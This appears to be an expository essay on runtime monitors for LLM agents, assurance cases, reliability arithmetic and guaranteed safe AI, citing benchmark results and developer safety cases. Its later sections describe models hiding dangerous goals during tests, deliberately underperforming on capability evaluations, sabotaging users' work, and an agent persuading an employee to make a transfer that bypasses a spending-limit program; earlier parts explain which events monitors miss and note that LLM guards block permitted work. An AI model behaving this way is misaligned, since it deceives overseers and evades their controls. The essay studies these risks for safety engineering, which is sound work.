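The 100% means that the agents obeyed the rules supplied to Agent-C. This is expected because Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C releases keeps the record consistent with those rules. The experiment could only have exposed a mistake in the proof or the program. The same applies to their 34 hostile scenarios, because an outcome counted as harmful only if the agent had broken a rule. Agents with Agent-C never caused harm in these scenarios, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a guard did so in 5 of 17 retail cases.

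The theorem does not predict how many tasks an agent will complete, so the measured completion figures are more informative. In the retail tests, agents completed more tasks within the rules when they used Agent-C. In the airline tests with Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec did slightly better than Agent-C on this measure, at 38.7% against 35.8%. Across both sets of ordinary tasks, Agent-C raised that model's average time per task from 333 to 480 seconds.

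*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automates rule-writing by using a language model to translate the instructions that come with an agent's tools into formal rules. A solver then checks the agent's calls against those rules. On 152 recorded runs, VIGIL caught 69 of 72 violations and wrongly flagged 8 of 80 harmless runs. AgentSpec caught 34 violations and wrongly flagged 12 harmless runs, while Claude Opus 4.6, judging without formal rules, caught 48 and wrongly flagged 5. VIGIL took an average of 4.4 seconds per run, almost all of it for the translation. Because the runs were recordings, these figures show how well VIGIL detects violations, but not what an agent would do after a refusal.

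Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, let agents continue after a refusal. Their monitor, ContrAgent, turns rules into automata and tells the agent why it rejected a call. They tested it with Gemini 2.5 Flash on SOPBench, which covers seven kinds of customer service and includes tasks that the rules forbid:

| Condition | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Median extra time per task |
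|---|---|---|---|
| no rules given | 91% | 32% | – |
| rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| second language model as guard | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

ContrAgent's largest loss was in healthcare, where the completion rate fell from 90% to 83%. The agent received the explanation and was free to try again, but didn't.

Other agents recover much less well. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on τ-bench while a second copy of the same model checked each action. The checks intercepted up to 94% of rule-breaking actions, a figure the paper also gives as a share of episodes. But in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without breaking a rule. After a refusal, they succeeded in at most 21% of cases. The complete system used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as an agent without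 it.

Enforcement in this setup wasn't strict, because the system let an action through after three rejected attempts. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) point out that the finding rests on a single study and needs replication. Results differed in a more recent benchmark, *TACT-Bench* (2026), where a guard blocked 7.1% of the 1,541 calls it checked, and 91.7% of the episodes with a block still ended in a safe state. But a safe state in a hostile conversation may only mean that the agent changed nothing it shouldn't have, which is easier than finishing a customer's task.

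The heaviest losses in these studies all occurred when a language model was the guard: DynaGuard on the retail tasks, the second model on SOPBench, and the small models that Sah and colleagues tested. So blocking itself does not seem to be the main cause. A guard that rejects permitted actions leaves even a capable agent unable to proceed, and a weak agent may fail after a justified refusal too. A stronger language model need not raise many false alarms. The judge in the VIGIL study raised few, although it missed a third of the violations.

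### Missing rules and missing events

Monitors can enforce only the rules that somebody has written down, and some rules are much easier to write than others. For the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, Xiao and colleagues formalised 37 rules that a monitor can check from the names, contents and order of tool calls. They left out rules that require facts from the shop's database. Some of the 37 may also matter little to customers. For example, all three policies in the benchmark forbid an agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same turn, but Claude 3.7 did this in 97–99% of the tasks it otherwise completed successfully.

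Li and colleagues found a more expensive gap in instructions that the chip company NVIDIA publishes for agents. The instructions set no limit on how often an agent may resubmit a failed job to a cluster of graphics processors, so an agent could keep running up costs without violating them. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem. In another case, the translation changed a rule that restricted bulk changes to a calendar. The formal version omitted the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged an agent for moving a single appointment.

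A monitor can enforce a correct rule only if it receives the events that the rule covers. One of VIGIL's three misses involved a script that packed a file into an archive and deleted the original. The policy required a check of the archive before the deletion, but the monitor received only one event, the call that started the script. A monitor that checks only tool calls also can't stop harm that an agent does through its replies. When Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded attacks on agents, 82% of the attacks that ContrAgent missed involved no malicious tool call.

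Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, states conditions under which blocking is certain to prevent violations:

- every effect passes through a point where the monitor can hold it back
- the system handles checks and effects one at a time
- the monitor rejects every action that would break the rule
- a rejection, or a failure of the monitor, really does stop the action.

The proof uses the same kind of induction as the proof for the bank balance. The original cash machines violate the second condition because two balance checks can happen before either withdrawal.

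Ferrando also tested what happens when a monitor receives too little information. An agent needed approval for an incident before sending a report about it. Some approvals and reports came through different software interfaces. When the monitors received all the relevant events, they blocked all six forbidden reports and allowed both permitted ones. When Ferrando removed the labels linking events to incidents, the monitor allowed a report about one incident because another had been approved. When the monitor received events from only one interface, it missed the approvals and blocked both permitted reports.

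A monitor also has to distinguish what an agent attempts from what happens. If it treats a blocked attempt as a permanent violation, it will reject everything the agent tries afterwards, including the right action. If it clears its record after each rejection, it may lose an approval that is still valid. Ferrando solves this by keeping the attempt in the record but judging each new request by the events that actually took place.

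### When no safe action is left

A car on an empty road can usually stop safely. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its simple controller has to keep it flying, which is much harder to verify than braking. Even a car may have no safe action left if a truck is following it too closely.

Software agents can get into similar situations when they must act and the monitor can only forbid actions. If a rule requires a confirmation after every refund, ContrAgent can remind the agent to send it and reports any confirmation still missing at the end of the session, but it can't make the agent write one. Agent-C likewise ends with an error if a required call is still outstanding.

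Rules can also conflict. If one rule requires a refund within an hour and another forbids refunds without a manager's approval, the agent will break the first whenever approval takes more than an hour. Xiao and colleagues use a program to check in advance whether all the rules can be satisfied together, but it would miss this conflict because both rules can be satisfied when the manager approves in time.

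Dantas and colleagues found that the guarantees of runtime monitors for agents cover only single steps or short sequences. Suppose an agent moves $500 between two accounts at different banks, with one call to withdraw the money and another to deposit it. The monitor allows the withdrawal, which breaks no rule, but correctly blocks the deposit because the second account is frozen and that bank's rules forbid it. Every call that went through was permitted, but the customer's $500 is now in neither account. To prevent this, the monitor would need to check the second account before allowing the withdrawal or be able to put the money back.

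## Combining proofs, tests and monitoring in one argument

Every call in the $500 transfer that went through obeyed the rules, but nobody had checked whether the rules together protected the customer's money. Engineers make that kind of check in an assurance case, a structured argument, with its evidence, that a system is fit for a stated use. If the argument is about safety, they usually call it a safety case. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes how engineers start with claims about which losses the system must avoid and how often each loss would be tolerable. They then collect evidence about the system and its development, and argue from the evidence to the claims. They can use an established claim about one part as evidence in the argument about the whole.

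### An assurance case for the cash machines

Suppose the bank claims that it can run the repaired cash machines for a year without serious losses to its customers or itself. A sketch of the case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No balance falls below zero | proof about the withdrawal operation; nightly check of all balances | no other program lowers a balance | a new fee might bypass the operation |
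| At most one request in 1,000 waits longer than 30 seconds | 3,000 test requests, all answered in time; a monitor with a clock | the tests resemble real traffic | the tests did not include a public holiday |
| The machines pay out no more than the bank subtracts | proofs about the programs at both ends | nobody can forge an approval | someone may steal the keys that protect the messages |
| Thefts stay below $50,000 a month | last year's losses; the anomaly detector's record | thieves keep using the same methods | they probably won't |

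Somebody also has to argue that these four claims are enough to support the main claim. They aren't, because none of them covers a customer who takes a phone call and walks away without taking her twenty dollars. The bank has to either add a claim about notes that the machine pulls back in or record the gap as a doubt.

Proof, tests and monitoring support the claim about balances in different ways. The proof covers every order in which messages can arrive. Tests of the finished system may reveal that one of the proof's assumptions is false, such as when a forgotten program also changes balances. The nightly check can catch a failing disk. But all three can share a mistake. If the prover, the testers and the auditors all use a definition of "balance" that leaves out pending fees, their evidence will agree even though customers are overdrawn.

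An assurance case also has to change when the system does. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) lists conditions for relying on AI agents that nobody fully understands, including explicit assumptions, evidence that others can inspect, a visible record of what remains unknown, and somebody responsible for keeping all this up to date. The same conditions suit the bank. If it introduces a monthly fee, somebody has to withdraw the claim about balances until the proof covers the fee.

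### A backup that may be perfect

The statistics of testing can support the number in the claim about waiting times, but it is less obvious how a proof can contribute to a number. Littlewood and Rushby found a way while thinking about Sizewell B, a nuclear power plant in England. The plant has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary runs about 100,000 lines of software, while the secondary is much simpler and does not depend on software.

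The primary system was originally supposed to fail on at most one demand in 10,000, a demand being an occasion when the reactor has to shut down. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues report in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011) that experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. The regulators settled for one in 1,000, partly because the engineers could claim higher reliability for the secondary system.

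If two systems each fail on one demand in 1,000, both will fail on one in a million only if their failures are independent. If the same demands are difficult for both, they may fail together on as many as one demand in 1,000. Knight and Leveson found many such shared failures in an experiment with 27 versions of a program.

Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by asking a different question about the backup. Call the complex system A and the simple one B. B is perfect if it never fails on any demand, however long it is in use. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect. Then

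P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B.

The inequality holds because a perfect B never fails. It is cautious, since it allows for an imperfect B that fails whenever A does. The equation holds because B either has a fault or doesn't, whatever the next demand is. For someone who already knows p_A and p_B, a failure of A on one demand is no evidence about whether B has a fault. If both probabilities are 10⁻³, the two systems fail together with probability at most 10⁻⁶.

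Littlewood and Rushby suggest interpreting the probability that a finished program is perfect as the chance of drawing a perfect one at random from all the programs that the same development process might have produced. If 1,000 plants each had their own version of the backup system, B, the backup might be perfect in 999 of them, while in the last one both systems might fail together on one demand in 1,000. The average chance of both failing on a demand would be one in a million, but the people living near the last plant would face a much higher risk.

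A proof that B meets its specification, a simple design and a long series of tests without a failure are all good reasons to assign p_B a small value. But p_B also has to cover the possibility that the specification is wrong, which no proof against that specification can reveal. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible, though they admit that in 2012 nobody had experience in estimating them.

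### Doubts that go together

Multiplying p_A and p_B is right only for someone who knows both. An assessor who is unsure has to average the product over all the values she thinks possible, and this average can be far larger than the product of the two averages. Suppose she believes there is one chance in 1,000 that everyone misunderstood how the reactor behaves, in which case A fails on every demand and B is imperfect. Otherwise, neither ever fails. Her average for each probability is 10⁻³, but her probability that A fails and B is imperfect is also 10⁻³, a thousand times the product of the averages.

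Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a probability C that A and B share such a mistake:

P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B.

Here P_A and P_B are the assessor's estimates assuming no shared mistake. British guidance for nuclear plants recommended never claiming less than 10⁻⁵ for failures with a common cause. With that value for C and 10⁻³ for both P_A and P_B, the limit is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. A better proof that makes P_B ten times smaller would lower the limit only to 1.01 × 10⁻⁵. At that point, the engineers should spend their time on the requirements that A and B share.

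Some doubts may be independent. In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, Burns and Littlewood apply the model to programs that must meet deadlines. Engineers measure how long A's tasks take, and calculate limits on how long B's tasks can take from models of its program and processor. A flaw in the measurements is then no reason to distrust the calculation. The argument depends on the deadlines being right, since a deadline too long for stable flight would make both A and B fail.

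### Perfect monitors and the wrong property

B can also be a monitor that raises an alarm when A fails. Littlewood and Rushby recommend proving such a monitor correct, or generating it from a formal specification. The rate of undetected failures is then at most A's failure rate times the probability that the monitor is imperfect, plus the rate of failures caused by anything A and the monitor share, such as a sensor. Two incidents show why a correct monitor may not be enough.

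In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks supplying them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling the pumps calculated the right commands but could not transmit them. A separate monitor checked for low fuel, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its alarm unless both pump computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect the designers chose this rule to avoid false alarms, and would instead have had the monitor check how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier.

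In 1997, an American Airlines Airbus A300 stalled several times in a row. A monitor on the aircraft treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data and triggered a reset. But the aircraft really was rolling that fast, and the reset blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor did what its designers specified, so a proof that it met its specification would not have helped.

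### How doubt limits a claim

Assessors are rarely certain that a failure probability is at most 10⁻³. More often, they are 99% sure of it. To decide whether to rely on the system for the next demand, an assessor needs the expected value, which is the average of all the failure probabilities she thinks possible, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Bishop and colleagues calculate how high this can be if she is willing to state only the 99%. In the worst case, the failure probability is exactly 10⁻³ if she is right and 1 if she is wrong, which gives

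0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099.

The expected value can therefore be about 0.011, eleven times the limit she was almost sure of. In general, if her doubt is x and the limit is y, the expected value is at most

x + y − xy.

The doubt is usually much larger than the limit, so it largely determines the result. Bishop and colleagues have heard assessors argue that if they are 99% sure of 10⁻⁵, they can treat 10⁻³ as certain. The formula gives 0.01001, about ten times the 10⁻³ they claim. To get an expected value of 10⁻³ from a limit of 10⁻⁴, they would have to be 99.91% sure of that limit.

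A few tests improve the worst case considerably, because a system that fails on every demand cannot pass even one. If an assessor is initially 99% sure that the failure probability is at most 0.0005, her expected failure probability could be as high as about 0.0105. After 50 representative demands without a failure, this maximum is less than 0.0006. More successes bring it closer to 0.0005 but never below, because she has not said how far below 0.0005 the true value might be.

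This floor disappears if she thinks the system may be perfect. Suppose she gives a backup a 50% chance of being perfect and a 50% chance of failing, on average, once in 1,000 demands. After 10,000 demands without a failure, the probability that it is imperfect falls to about one in 22,000. A proof can justify the initial 50% chance of perfection, and the tests then raise it. But if an imperfect backup would fail only once in a million demands, the same tests would hardly change that probability.

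An estimate of the probability that a system is perfect also supports claims about its whole lifetime. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, mentions this as one reason for making such an estimate. A system that is perfect with 99% probability has at least a 99% chance of never failing, however many demands it receives. By contrast, a system that fails on average once in 1,000 demands will almost certainly fail within the first 10,000.

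The same calculation gives even more pessimistic results for two systems. *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) makes no assumption about how an assessor's doubts about the two systems are related. Suppose she is 95% sure that p_A is below 10⁻⁵ and 95% sure that p_B is below 10⁻². She can then be at least 90% sure that their product is below 10⁻⁷. Yet the expected value of the product could be as high as about 0.05, because both bounds could be wrong together. If she is also certain that p_A is below 10⁻³ and p_B is below 10⁻¹, the worst case falls to about 5 × 10⁻⁶, so certainty about loose bounds can lower the expected value more than near-certainty about tight ones.

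### World model, specification and verifier

In 2024, David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed an approach to advanced AI called guaranteed safe AI. It has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee can be probabilistic, for example that the system causes a certain kind of harm at most once in a million years of operation. The braking car with a simple backup controller is a small example. Its world model consists of the equations of motion and the limits on brakes and obstacles.

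A proof covers every situation the world model allows, and nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme based on these ideas, Ammann (2026) expects people to concentrate on auditing the specification and the assumptions. Max Tegmark, another co-author of the proposal, describes an early success in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, though he calls it a toy example. Software extracted an algorithm for addition from a neural network and turned it into Python code. A proof in Dafny then showed that the code adds any two numbers correctly, including numbers not in the training data.

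The main objection is that no proof can show that the world model matches the world. In the 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules. Even with such rules, he thinks, it would be very hard to measure the starting conditions accurately enough for a strong guarantee. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic says that a sufficiently detailed model of biology would take something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", and that scientists don't even know what much of the RNA in the human body does. Fetzer had raised a similar objection about computer chips, but engineers at least build chips to match their descriptions.

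The specification is just as hard to validate. A rule against harming people would have to state which risks are acceptable and to whom, and it is no easier to formalise than the bank's rule about suspicious withdrawals.

The formula from Bishop and colleagues shows how much these objections matter. Suppose a verifier proves that the probability of a catastrophe is at most 10⁻⁶ in the world model, and assessors are 99% sure that the real probability is no higher. Their expected probability of a catastrophe may still be about 0.01. Better evidence about the world model would lower that figure, whereas proving a limit of 10⁻⁹ would make practically no difference.

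Supporters of the approach accept that the world model need not predict everything. Ammann's programme aims for models that can represent ignorance, so that modellers don't have to invent probabilities they don't know. A specification could limit how much an action raises the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. Monitors would compare observations with the world model and report discrepancies. These are good solutions where loose assumptions are enough, as in the proof about the self-driving car. But the more behaviour a model allows, the fewer actions one can prove safe, and a monitor helps only if the discrepancy appears while a safe action is still available.

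In reply, one of the proposal's co-authors accepted most of Dickson's specific points but not his conclusion. The co-author predicted that attackers will become much more powerful and AI systems much better at mathematics, so the limited use of formal methods so far may be a poor guide to the future. The second prediction has held up well, since AI agents have recently succeeded at writing Lean proofs. But learning what an unknown molecule does in the gut takes experiments, however good the prover is.

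### From gatekeepers to firewalls

The British research agency ARIA began funding work on these ideas in mid-2024, through a programme that Dalrymple launched. According to Ammann, who has since succeeded him as director, the original aim was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Success was supposed to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper".

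In November 2025, the programme cancelled the competition to choose a team to develop specialised AI for this purpose. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he now expected general models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. The programme moved £18 million into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. By May 2026, Ammann thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers was less likely, and had chosen cybersecurity as the first application. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

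Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. This is a much easier problem than the original one, because a firewall receives only data and its designers can state fairly precisely which data it should let through. A decade earlier, an American military research programme had shown that verified software can be made meaningfully secure. Hatfield-Dodds also welcomes verified tools but does not think they can replace work on the safety of AI itself. A firewall can keep out an attacker who uses AI, but it guarantees little about an AI agent that the power company has let in. In 2026, no general-purpose AI system yet operated under the kind of guarantee proposed in 2024.

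### Safety cases for AI models

The safety cases that AI developers have published rely almost entirely on observation. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind argued that a model that understands little about its own situation and is bad at evading oversight is very unlikely to cause severe harm by secretly working against its developers. As evidence, they gave models five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and none reached a worrying level.

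Later that year, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the work of people who relied on it. Anthropic judged this risk very low but not completely negligible. Its argument combined evidence that the model had no consistent dangerous goals, that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected, and that existing safeguards would catch some attempts.

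Guaranteed safe AI is meant to provide an exact limit that holds in a model of the world, while these safety cases reach a vaguer conclusion about a system that people use. "Very low" is hard to combine with other estimates because it gives neither a limit nor a level of confidence in one. But the developers' evidence comes from the AI model itself, so they don't have to assume that a mathematical description of it is accurate.

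The different kinds of evidence in such a case may fail together, like Littlewood and Rushby's two systems. A model that recognises when it is being tested may hide dangerous goals during some tests and deliberately do badly on others that measure its abilities, making both results misleading for the same reason. The argument from inability also stops holding once a new model passes the tests its predecessors failed.

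A proof can still strengthen a safety case of this kind if it concerns a small program around the AI model. Suppose all of an agent's payments have to go through a program that enforces a spending limit, and assessors are 99.9% sure that this program is perfect. The chance that the agent's payments ever exceed the limit is then at most 0.1%, even if the agent constantly tries to exceed it and nobody trusts the agent's test results. This bound doesn't assume independence, because it holds however the agent behaves. It doesn't cover transfers that the agent persuades an employee to make, because those don't go through the program.
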